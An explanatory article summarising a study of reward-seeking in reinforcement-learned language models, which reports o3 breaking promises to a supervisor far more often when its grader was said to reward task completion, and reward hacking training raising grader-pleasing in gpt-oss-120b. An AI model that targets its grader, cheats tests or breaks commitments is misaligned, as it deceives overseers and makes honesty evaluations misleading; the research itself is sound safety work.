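In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check a result by running tests or comparing the final answer with a known one. Training a model on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has the main advantages of training against a fixed toxicity classifier, and its score usually measures the real goal more closely.

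But tests can have loopholes, and a capable model may learn something more general than how to exploit a particular one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to do whatever they believe is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores their output. A modern reasoning model can consider what a grader is likely to check, whereas a GPT-2 policy could drift towards a classifier's errors without representing the classifier at all.

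In ordinary tests, a model that tries to please its grader may behave like one that tries to do what its developers want. To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt because that could have revealed to the model that it was being tested.

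Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they needed it to finish. The researchers tried this at an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training:

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward finishing | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward honesty |
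|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely, in both directions. It was mostly honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so an honesty test in those conditions would have given a misleadingly good result.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two. The models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and the company, changed much less.

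Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. The invented documents can also change behaviour in unintended ways. At the early stage of o3's training, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

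Højmark and colleagues' experiments focused on programming, where training with automatic checks is common, but their definition of a grader also includes reward models learned from human comparisons. Replacing a fixed scorer with such a reward model therefore wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to aim for whatever its grader rewards.
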